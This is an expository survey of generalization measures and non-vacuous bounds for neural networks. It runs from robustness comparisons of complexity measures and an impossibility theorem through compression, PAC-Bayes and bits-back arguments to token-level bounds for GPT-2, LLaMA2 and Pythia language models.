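"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" (Dziugaite et al., 2020) compares 24 measures on networks trained with 1,000 combinations of depth, width, learning rate, training-set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each. For pairs of combinations that differ in one setting, it reports how often each measure predicts the wrong network to have the larger gap. This error rate is 0 for a perfect measure and 50% for random guessing. A measure's main score is its highest error rate over all the pairs.

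Some differences between generalization gaps are too small to measure with a test set of 10,000 images. Dziugaite and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to filter these out, in effect discarding differences below about 2 percentage points. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width remained. Without such a filter, many of the comparisons used to test whether a measure predicts the effect of width would reflect noise.

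Every measure had an error rate of 100% for at least one pair of combinations. Because a single pair can produce this result, Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at each setting separately. Most measures reliably predicted that more training data would reduce the gap, although in small networks some measures based on Frobenius norms rose with the amount of data. All the measures had trouble predicting the effects of depth and width. For comparisons of depth on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout.

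Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a straight line from each measure to the size of the gap. For many measures, the line had a lower worst-case error than predicting the same gap for every network, so those measures did carry some information about the gap. Path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures did best in this test, which broadly agrees with the earlier averages.

### Measures that track the gap without causing it

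A norm can predict the gap and even appear in a valid bound without affecting the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues show this with support vector machines, which separate two categories with a flat boundary. The method chooses the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the categories lie far apart, a small vector is enough, and a bound that grows with its norm guarantees a low error. But doubling the vector after training leaves the boundary unchanged, so the predictions and the error stay the same.

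Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found similar behaviour in deep networks. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. With one common optimizer, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as they added data. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm above 100,000. These changes barely affected the test error.

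When a network's normalization layers cancel the scale of its weights, two training schedules can provably produce networks that compute the same function at every step, even though their weights differ in size by any factor. Measures that depend on the size of the weights can therefore grow enormously while the test error stays the same.

One could argue that a measure should respond to the choice of optimizer, because optimizers influence generalization. Zhang and Louis agree when the optimizer changes the predictions, but object to measures that change a lot when the predictions and test error stay almost the same. Parameter count is nearly perfect by their score for this kind of instability, but this is weak evidence in its favor, because it also stays the same when a change of optimizer or data affects the generalization gap.

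A PAC-Bayes measure that performed fairly well in Jiang and colleagues' study was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors differ widely. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly and was close to the test errors. They estimate this probability with a Gaussian process, so the bound can't reflect the effect of the optimizer.

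The results of other recent comparisons also depend on which networks they include. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), the path norm has a τ of −0.15 when new data come from the same source as the training data, compared with 0.37 in Jiang and colleagues' study. The τ values for the spectral and PAC-Bayes measures are mostly negative too. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) tests an estimate based on a classical correction for overfitting. On a reduced version of MNIST, the estimate's τ ranges from −0.44 to 0.24 across four architectures, and it works best when parameters greatly outnumber examples.

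*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports correlations separately for each training recipe, because a recipe can shift both the measure and the gap. Among networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images, sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the 2019 sharpness scores would suggest. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang, Shi and colleagues propose a measure computed from the training run, which correlated above 0.9 with the generalization error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

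### A limit on all such measures

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, in the over-parameterized setting, no formula for the generalization gap can be accurate for every learning algorithm and every source of data if it uses only the training set, the learned hypothesis and the class of possible hypotheses.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible pictures, all equally likely, and the class of networks can label them "cat" or "dog" in every possible way. Training on 50,000 pictures returns a network that fits their labels and leaves at least 50,000 pictures unseen. If the algorithm happens to favour the true labelling, the network also makes no errors on the unseen pictures. If the unseen labels are unrelated to the network's answers, it gets about half of them wrong, so its expected error over all pictures is at least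 about 25%. The training set and the network can be identical in both cases. Any formula based only on these gives the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least about 12.5 points in one of them.

Gastpar and colleagues show that such errors are common across algorithms and labellings. A test set avoids the problem because it includes some of the labels not used in training.

Tailoring the formula to the training algorithm helps only in part. An algorithm that learns some rules well from few examples must favour those rules. If the true rule is a different one that agrees with a favoured rule on the training set, the algorithm still returns the favoured rule and is wrong on new data. The training set would be the same if the favoured rule were true, so the formula gives the same estimate in both cases. For one family of algorithms that learn parity rules (whether the number of 1s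 among certain input bits is odd), no formula can reliably estimate the error to within 25 percentage points.

Description-length bounds have the same limit, since only a few networks can have short codewords. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for over-parameterized models state the data sources or algorithms for which they expect it to be tight. They acknowledge the counterargument that a bound may not need to be tight in every case, since one can compute it for a particular trained network and compare it with the test error.

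## Shorter descriptions of the weights

A short description of a particular trained network gives a valid bound on its generalization gap, even though no formula for the gap is accurate for every trained network. With 50,000 training pictures, the description-length bound reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits, so the description of a network with a million weights can use only about one bit for every seven weights. A code can stay within this limit by leaving most weights out, storing them coarsely, generating them from a random seed, or not fixing them exactly.

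### Sparse weights

Setting small weights to zero, known as pruning, often barely affects a trained network. The code then needs to list only the remaining weights, but it must also record where they go. Neyshabur's Theorem 2 covers a network with n possible weights, of which s are not zero. If these take k distinct values of b bits each, the description needs at most

kb + s · log2(kn) + 3 log2 n bits

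The first term lists the values. Each non-zero weight then takes log2 n bits to give its position and log2 k bits to identify its value. The last term records the counts.

The description length depends on the size of the full network, n, only through a logarithm, but recording the positions of the non-zero weights still takes many bits. In the fully connected network with 256 million weights, each position takes 28 bits. With 16-bit values and no sharing, a non-zero weight takes about 55 bits in total. The budget of 144,000 bits is then enough for about 2,600 of the 256 million weights.

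Convolutional networks use the same weights at many positions, which shortens the description only if the pattern of sharing is simple. Neyshabur's convolutional network has 1.45 million parameters. Written as a special case of the fully connected network, it has 3.42 million non-zero weights, as many as its locally connected counterpart. The code in Theorem 2 uses 23 million bits for the values and 166 million for positions and pointers to values. Writing a separate value for every non-zero weight would take only 150 million bits in total, because a pointer to one of 1.45 million values takes 20.5 bits, more than the 16-bit value itself. A short program that copies each filter to every position replaces the positions and pointers and reduces the total to about 23 million bits.

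Neyshabur's training method, β-LASSO, makes networks sparse by penalizing the absolute size of the weights and setting any weight below a threshold to zero. On CIFAR-10 it raised the accuracy of the shallow fully connected network from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the 85.9% of the locally connected one. The first layer's connections became local, although the method uses no information about which pixels are neighbours. But that layer alone kept more weights than the roughly 36,000 in the first layer of the convolutional version, so the bound is still vacuous.

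Storing the gaps between successive positions takes fewer bits than storing each position separately. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, pruned LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, until only 1.5% of the weights remained. Storing a separate position for each of these roughly 6,500 weights would take about 121,000 bits. Zhou and colleagues stored the gaps instead, which need only about 48,000 bits if the remaining weights are spread evenly, because this code uses no bits to record the order in which the weights are listed.

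### Coarse values and entropy coding

Quantization reduces the number of bits needed for each weight's value. Zhou and colleagues allowed 16 values per layer, so each remaining weight needed only a 4-bit index into a list of those values, or about 26,000 bits in total. The whole description took 66,000 bits, compared with 13.8 million for the parameter code at 32 bits per weight. The 66,000 bits are slightly less than the sum of the two estimates, probably because pruning removed more weights from some layers than from others.

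If some values are more common than others, giving them shorter codewords saves more. Suppose four values occur with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 then use 1.75 bits per weight on average, instead of 2. This average equals the entropy of the frequencies,

H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i

and no prefix-free code for single weights can have a lower average. Arithmetic coding, which turns the whole list of weights into one long codeword, comes within about two bits of H times the number of weights.

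Entropy coding can use less than one bit per weight, which rounding each weight separately can't do. If 98.5% of the weights are zero, recording which ones are zero takes 0.11 bits per weight. Pruning is a special case of quantization in which one value, zero, is very common.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues give a complete formula in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. For d numbers that take V different values, the description needs at most

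d · H + V · (16 + log2 d) + 2 bits

with d · H and log2 d each rounded up to a whole number. The middle term lists the V values at 16 bits each and records how often each one occurs. Because the description includes the values, training can adjust them along with the weights.

### Training in a random subspace

Pruning still requires positions. Li, Farkhoor, Liu and Yosinski introduced a method in 2018 that doesn't. They trained networks with N weights while adjusting only d numbers, where d is much smaller than N. The weights are

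θ = θ0 + P w

Here θ0 is the list of N random starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with N rows and d columns, and w holds the d trained numbers. Changing one trained number moves all N weights in a random direction. Li and colleagues looked for the smallest d at which a network could fit its training data, and used it to measure how hard the task was.

A random-number generator can produce θ0 and P from a short seed. If someone fixes the seed before seeing the data, it is part of the decoder and adds nothing to the description length. The description then consists of w and a few settings, such as d.

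Lotfi and colleagues combined this method with quantization and arithmetic coding. For CIFAR-10, they trained 3,500 numbers and quantized them to seven values. A distribution over seven values has an entropy of at most 2.81 bits, so the formula gives at most 9,826 + 196 + 2 bits, or about 10,000. When they replaced the subspace with pruning but kept the other steps, the description took 474,000 bits and the bound was vacuous.

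For big networks, a matrix P with N × d random entries is too large to handle. Lotfi and colleagues instead built P from two much smaller random matrices. Training was far faster, and the networks fitted the data about as well.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

All these codes describe one exact setting of the weights. A PAC-Bayes bound instead covers a distribution Q over settings. To classify a picture, the predictor draws a set of weights from Q and uses the resulting network. Its training error and expected error are averages over these draws. The bound requires a prior P fixed before seeing the data, but Q may depend on the data.

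The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q is from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) over hypotheses h drawn from Q

In the version that Dziugaite and Roy use, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl( training error of Q ‖ expected error of Q ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m − 1)

The left side is the distance between two error rates from the kl inequality. A looser form resembles the description-length bound:

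gap ≤ sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis with prior weight 2^-L, the divergence is L ln 2. The bound is then almost the same as before, with an extra ln m term that adds the equivalent of about 16 bits for 50,000 examples.

The proof replaces the union bound with an average. For a single fixed hypothesis, let D be the kl distance between its training error and its expected error. Over random training sets, the average of e^(mD) is at most 2√m. It stays below that limit if we also average over hypotheses drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P for the actual training set exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. A general inequality then allows a switch from P to any Q:

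average of mD over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( average of e^(mD) over P )

Dividing by m gives a bound of the same kind, with slightly different small terms.

### The bits-back argument

In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp interpreted the KL divergence as a code length. Suppose a weight can take 1,024 values, all equally likely under the prior, and 256 of them work equally well. Naming one value takes 10 bits. But the sender can pick any of the 256, and can use that choice to transmit 8 bits of an unrelated message. A receiver who has the weights and the training labels can repeat the training, find the same 256 acceptable values, and read the 8 bits from the one chosen. Subtracting those 8 bits from the original 10 leaves 2 bits for the weight itself.

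In general, describing a random draw h from Q with a code based on P takes H(Q, P) bits, the average of log2(1/P(h)). The sender gets back H(Q) bits, the entropy of Q, so the net length is H(Q, P) − H(Q), which is the KL divergence in bits. The generalization bound uses the KL divergence directly, so nobody has to send a second message.

In the example, the acceptable values have a quarter of the prior probability, so the description length is log2 4 = 2 bits. This length depends on the prior probability of the whole region of good weights, while the parameter code specifies a single point in it. PAC-Bayes therefore counts together the probability that a uniform prior spreads over near-copies of the same network.

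According to Dziugaite and Roy, Hinton and van Camp used the idea in training. They minimized the sum of the squared error and the KL divergence for networks with four hidden units, trained on a few hundred examples, but didn't calculate a generalization bound.

### Why flat directions cost few bits

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean w0 and standard deviation τ, and Q is a normal distribution with mean w and standard deviation σ. The weight then contributes

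½ · ( σ²/τ² − 1 + (w − w0)²/τ² ) + ln(τ/σ)

to the KL divergence. The cost is zero if Q equals the prior. When σ is much smaller than τ, each further tenfold reduction in σ adds about ln 10, or 3.3 bits, which is the cost of one more decimal digit.

The training error limits how large σ can be. In a flat direction, changing the weight hardly affects the loss, so σ can stay close to τ and describing the weight takes almost no bits. In a sharp direction, σ must be small and the weight must be described to many digits. If 990,000 of a million weights take almost no bits and the other 10,000 take 5 bits each, the total is about 50,000 bits, well within the budget. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flat minima to short descriptions in 1997 and proposed a training method that searches for large regions of similar networks.

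Flatness alone doesn't determine the bound. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes how much noise each weight tolerates. The KL divergence compares the noise with a prior fixed in advance. It also grows with the weights' distance from the prior's centre, so a flat solution far from that centre can still have a large KL divergence.

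### Volume in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the region of good weights shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the weights whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible. For small ε, it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(r − 1)

where c is a constant, λ is called the learning coefficient, and r is a whole number of at least 1.

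Two models with the same number of weights can have different learning coefficients λ. In this example, each model has two weights with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and weights are good if their excess loss is at most ε = 1/50,000. If the excess loss is w1² + w2², the good weights form a small disc with 0.0016% of the prior probability, which takes 16 bits to specify. If the excess loss is (w1·w2)², they form a cross along both axes, because either weight can be large if the other is near zero. The cross has 2.9% of the prior probability and takes 5 bits to specify. λ is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross.

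If Q is the prior restricted to the region with prior volume V(ε), its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/V(ε)). At ε = 1/m, this is about λ ln m. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ equals N/2, and the divergence is the classical penalty (N/2) ln m. Neural networks have many directions in which the loss stays flat, so λ can be much smaller than N/2. The theory thus replaces the number of parameters with a measure of how many effectively matter near the best solutions.

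These results hold for a fixed model as m goes to infinity, so λ ln m alone is not a guarantee for a network trained on 50,000 pictures. The learning coefficient also depends on the unknown source of the data. Researchers estimate a local version by sampling weights near the trained ones, but such an estimate is not enough to prove a bound.

### Numerical bounds for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy built on work by John Langford and Rich Caruana, who in 2001 bounded the error of networks with two hidden units. Langford and Caruana measured how far they could move each weight before the training error rose. This method fails for large networks because almost any single weight can change a lot without any effect, although changing many together raises the error.

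Dziugaite and Roy instead minimized the PAC-Bayes bound itself. They first trained their two-category MNIST networks in the usual way, then gave each weight its own mean and variance and adjusted these by gradient descent to lower the bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which don't depend on the data, so the description length reflects only how far training moved each weight.

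For the network with 471,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 weights. The randomized network's test error was 3.4%, and the bound on it was 16.1%. A network with five times as many parameters needed only 1.7 times as many bits. With random labels, the KL divergence rose to about 290,000 bits, more than five times the length of a list of the labels, and the bound was vacuous.

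In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) derived compressibility from a measurable property. They added noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that it faded quickly in the layers above. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input strongly in some directions and weakly in others. The signal in a trained network mostly follows the strong directions, while noise spreads over all of them. A matrix limited to fewer directions can therefore produce almost the same output. For a layer that connects 512 units to 512 others, a matrix limited to 20 directions needs 20,480 numbers instead of 262,144.

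Arora and colleagues' theorem applies if a compressed network with q parameters, each with r possible values, matches every output of the original to within γ on all m training pictures. The expected error of the compressed network is then at most the share of training pictures on which the original has a margin below γ, plus a term proportional to sqrt(q log r / m). The compressed network needs fewer parameters than a direct count of the original's, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant in the last term, and Zhou and colleagues classify the resulting bounds as vacuous for both MNIST and ImageNet.

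Zhou and colleagues combined compression with noise. Adding noise to LeNet-5's remaining weights barely affected its accuracy and, through the bits-back effect, cut the description from 66,000 to 51,000 bits, a saving of about 2.4 bits per remaining weight. They then obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, using MobileNet, a network designed to be small.

| Study | Data | Parameters | Description length | Bound on error | Measured error |
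|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 471,000 | 7,400 bits | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 2.4 million | 12,300 bits | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST, ten classes | 431,000 | 51,000 bits | 46% | Training error near 0 (implied by the bound) |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | About 1.6 million | 2.9 million bits | 96.5% | About 40% |
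| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | About 63,000 | 10,000 bits | 58.2% | Training error roughly 30% (implied by the bound) |

The ImageNet bound is easy to check by hand. The description takes 350 KiB, and 350 × 8,192 is 2.87 million bits. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 1.99 million, and dividing by the 1,281,167 training pictures gives 1.55. With noise, the network gets 35% of its training pictures wrong. The bound is therefore the error rate p at which kl(0.35‖p) reaches 1.55. Trying p = 0.965 gives

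0.35 · ln(0.35/0.965) + 0.65 · ln(0.65/0.035) = −0.355 + 1.899 = 1.544

so p is about 96.5%, in agreement with the published figure, although Zhou and colleagues used another PAC-Bayes inequality. The square-root form would give 0.35 + 0.88, or 123%. Guessing among 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9%, so the guarantee is better than guessing, but only just.

Zhou and colleagues estimated that compressing a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy to 30 KiB would give a useful guarantee, because the same calculation would bound its error at about 32%, close to the true 30%. They also pruned networks trained on partly random labels. Removing half the weights harmed none of them, but with further pruning, the networks trained on a larger share of random labels lost training accuracy faster.

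Lotfi and colleagues lowered the MNIST bound to 11.6%, with a description of about 3,100 bits, and the ImageNet bound to 93.5%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network got a better bound than a fully connected one with the same number of parameters. Shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way removed this advantage, and shuffling the labels made all the bounds vacuous. The bounds therefore depend on how well the network matches the data, which parameter count doesn't measure.

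Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%, because the description then has to cover only the changes to that network. Training the starting network on part of the CIFAR-10 data and computing the bound on the rest lowered it to 16.6%. But the best result came from making no further changes to the starting network, so the method amounted to an ordinary test on held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing from such a bound about how the starting network came to generalize.

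Their best CIFAR-10 network has only slightly more parameters than there are training images. Larger versions compressed by a greater factor, but their descriptions still grew slowly, so the bound got worse with size, even though larger networks usually perform better in practice. Rissanen's principle uses the total length of the weights plus the labels given the weights. This total favoured larger networks than the bound did, and at its lowest it was 8.6 KB, compared with 20.3 KB for a plain list of the labels. Describing the training run instead of the weights is another attempt to remove the dependence on size.

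### The guarantee covers a different network

Most of these bounds apply to the compressed or randomized network, not the original network that people use. Langford and Caruana acknowledged this in their title, *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem would cover the original only if the two networks had similar losses on all inputs, and they checked this only on the training set. Lotfi and colleagues also leave open whether their bounds apply to the original network.

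The original network's error is at most the randomized network's error plus the rate at which the two disagree on new pictures. Estimating that rate requires new pictures but no labels. In Dziugaite and Roy's smallest case in the table, the original has a test error of 1.8% and the randomized network 3.4%. With two categories, the networks can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most about 5% of the test pictures. A guarantee of 16.1% for the randomized network then becomes roughly 21% for the original, plus a small margin for error in estimating the disagreement rate.

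The same step fails for harder tasks. A bound of 58.2% with a 10,000-bit description implies that Lotfi and colleagues' compressed CIFAR-10 network gets roughly 30% of its training pictures wrong. If the original network fits nearly all of them, the two networks disagree on about 30%. If they disagreed about as often on new pictures, the bound on the original's error would rise to nearly 90%, about the error rate of guessing. For their ImageNet network, the bound implies a training error of roughly 70%. These descriptions are short partly because the compressed networks are much less accurate than the originals. This is less of a problem when the compression is mild, as with some quantized language models.

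Another response is to use the compressed network itself, since the guarantee covers it. With two categories, another option is a majority vote of all the networks in Q. The majority can be wrong only if at least half of the votes are wrong, so its error is at most twice the average error of the networks. Voting removes the randomness, but the resulting bound is twice as large and still doesn't cover the original network.

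*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended Arora and colleagues' bounds from the compressed network to the original one, for networks with the required stability to noise. This extension doesn't by itself make a vacuous bound informative. The same framework also gives simple proofs of the strongest known bounds for support vector machines and boosting.

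### A 2025 attempt to bound unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, present a bound that uses no compression or noise. It assumes independent examples, a bounded loss, and a division of the input space into regions chosen without using the training set or the trained model. The bound is the training error plus terms that depend on the number of regions, the number of training examples in each region, and the chosen failure probability.

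Than and Phan computed a bound on the test error of 30 networks trained on ImageNet, some with more than 600 million parameters, using 200 regions. For one version of ResNet-50, the training error is 13.1% and the test error is 23.9%. The bound is 49.8% with randomly placed regions and 39.6% with regions based on separate ImageNet pictures. All 30 bounds are far below the 99.9% error of guessing.

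However, the theorem can't be correct for networks that depend on the training data. With randomly placed regions, the added terms come to 36.65 percentage points for every network, because they don't depend on the network or its labels. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network learned 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. The theorem's assumptions hold for this network too, so its error on new pictures should be at most 4.8% + 36.65%, or about 41%, but it was actually 99.89%.

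The mistake is in how the proof handles the model's dependence on the data. Than and Phan condition on the trained model and then treat the training examples as if they were still independent draws from the original source. But knowing the trained model also gives information about the examples, such as that the model fits them well. Hoeffding's inequality fails after training for the same reason.

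The argument works for a model chosen without the training set, but Hoeffding's inequality already covers that case. With 1.28 million pictures and a failure probability of 5%, the inequality's margin is only 0.11 percentage points.

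## Bounds for language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. Whether a description-length bound on this loss is informative depends mostly on whether an example is defined as a document or a token.

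### Documents or tokens

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. OpenWebText, a public imitation of its training data, contains about 8 million documents and 9 billion tokens. At that size, there are about 15 parameters per document but about 73 tokens per parameter. According to Finzi and colleagues, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

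The ratio of tokens to parameters follows from how developers spend computation. With a fixed budget, they can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the resulting loss is roughly

E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that no model could avoid, and experiments supply the other constants. Since α and β are nearly equal, the best use of a larger budget is to increase N and D in the same proportion. Finzi and colleagues use a later estimate of the constants, which gives about 20 tokens per parameter at every size. Models trained in this ratio are compute-optimal.

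For a compute-optimal model stored at b bits per parameter, the parameter code takes b/20 bits per training token. At 4 bits per parameter this is 0.2 bits, well below the 2.9 bits per example at which the square-root bound becomes vacuous. Suppose the loss is 1 when the model's most probable token is wrong and 0 otherwise. If tokens could serve as examples, the bound on the gap would be 26 percentage points at 4 bits per parameter and 53 points at 16 bits, whether the model has a billion parameters or a hundred billion.

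Two of the theorem's assumptions stand in the way, because tokens are not independent examples and the logarithmic loss has no upper limit.

### Mixing in a uniform prediction

The remedy for the unbounded loss is prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's prediction with a uniform one. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a mixing weight α between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the exponent above), the smoothed probability of a token is

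(1 − α) · (the model's probability) + α/V

No token now has a probability below α/V, so the loss can't exceed log2(V/α) bits. Its range has width Δ = log2(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and the bound on the gap is proportional to Δ.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits. The guarantee covers the smoothed model, whose worst possible loss is 18.9 bits when α = 0.1. Smoothing with this α raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. With α = 0.001, smoothing raises the loss by almost nothing, but the worst possible loss is 25.6 bits.

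### Document-level bounds

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) derived the first informative bounds for language models by treating whole documents as the independent examples. They averaged the loss over each document's tokens, smoothed the predictions, and applied the standard theorem.

With eight million examples and a loss range of 16 bits, the description must be at most about 360,000 bits long to keep the gap below 2 bits per token. That is one bit for every 340 parameters of GPT-2 small. The researchers therefore combined the random-subspace method from their image bounds with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. They called the combination SubLoRA.

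The best bound for GPT-2 small was 12.12 bits per token with compression and 70.76 without it. The compressed bound is informative because it is below the 15.62 bits per token that random guessing gives. But it covers only the compressed model, which wrote ungrammatical text and was too poor for practical use. Compression raised the loss on held-out text from 4.35 to 10.53 bits per token.

### Token-level bounds

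Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed the need for independent examples. For a fixed model, they take the expected loss on each token, given all the earlier ones, and subtract the actual loss. This difference averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so the running total of the differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

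Hoeffding's proof needs independence at only one step, where it splits the average of an exponential of the sum into one factor per example. For a martingale, one can remove the factors one at a time, starting from the last token. Given everything before it, the last factor obeys the same limit as in the independent case, and then so does the one before it. The result is Azuma's inequality, which has the same form as Hoeffding's. Dividing δ among the hypotheses as before gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

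average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ · sqrt( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2D) )

The left side averages the expected loss on the next token over the contexts in the training text. If that text contains "She poured the tea into her", the bound covers other words that could have followed, such as "cup" or "mug", but not sentences that begin differently. A model that predicted well after every training context and badly after all others would satisfy the theorem.

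Lotfi and colleagues reply that a small loss on resampled tokens already requires generalization, because many contexts allow many continuations. A model that had only memorized the original next token would do badly when another was drawn. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using a larger model to resample the tokens. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with the models' published accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is weak support because it covers only four model sizes, and almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly.

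With tokens as examples, the bound for SubLoRA is 10.49 bits. Milder compression gives lower bounds. Training GPT-2 small with Monarch matrices, which are structured to need fewer parameters than full matrices, gives 7.65 bits, and quantizing the published model after ordinary training gives 7.61 bits. The table shows bounds for quantized versions of GPT-2 on OpenWebText and for 2-bit versions of Meta's LLaMA2 on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

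| Model | Parameters | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Loss from guessing (bits) | Bound on wrong first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

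These were the first informative bounds for language models that people use and that write good text. But the bounds get worse as the LLaMA2 models get larger, even though the larger models predict the text better. The amount of text is the same for all three models, so the 7-billion-parameter model has 171 tokens per parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model has 17. At exactly 2 bits per parameter, the formula adds about 6 percentage points to the first-guess error of the smaller model and 20 to that of the larger one.

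Meta hasn't published LLaMA2's training data, so nobody knows how much of Amber it includes. The bounds hold however much that is, because the theorem covers every hypothesis in the code. But if it includes none, Amber would be an ordinary test set, and the bound would need no description-length term.

Lotfi and colleagues also checked whether the bounds reflect more than simple word statistics. They compared GPT-2 small with Markov chains, which store how often each token follows the k tokens before it, and they trained versions of GPT-2 that could see only k tokens.

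| Tokens of context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for quantized GPT-2 small (bits) | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Bound for Markov chain (bits) | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

The Markov chain has a better bound than GPT-2 when the context is short. Its table of counts grows so fast with context length that its bound becomes vacuous at four tokens, while GPT-2 can use the extra context without a longer description. In another experiment, models were trained on number sequences and then quantized. As the quantization became coarser, they lost accuracy on random sequences much sooner than on sequences that followed a rule.

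### A bound for compute-optimal models

Finzi and colleagues bound the same quantity but replace Azuma's inequality, which uses only the range of the loss, with one that also uses its variation. The resulting bound resembles the faster one for classifiers without training errors, where the gap shrinks in proportion to L/m instead of its square root. Freedman's inequality also uses variation to bound martingales, but it requires the true variance, which is unknown, so they proved a version computable from the training text. Their version measures variation by how far the loss on each token is from the expected loss under the model's own probabilities.

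Let C be the description length per token, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For N parameters at b bits each,

C = (N/D) · b ln 2 + a negligible term for δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of the quantized and smoothed model is at most the training loss of the original model plus four terms:

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

They illustrate the formula with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, which makes C about 1/9.

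| Term | What it depends on | Value (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Description length times the loss from guessing, about 11 nats | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation of the loss, with Σ about 1/10 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Cost of smoothing | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | Rise in training loss when the weights have 3 bits | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8 nats per token. A typical training loss is 2 nats, so the model's expected loss is at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to about 45. With the same C, the main term of the Azuma bound would be about 2.6 nats instead of 1.22.

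The measurements come from Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the training text and many intermediate versions of each model, so Finzi and colleagues could pick, for each size, a version trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smallest models, no saved version was close enough to this ratio, so they interpolated. They quantized the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method, and estimated the losses on 10,000 tokens in context.

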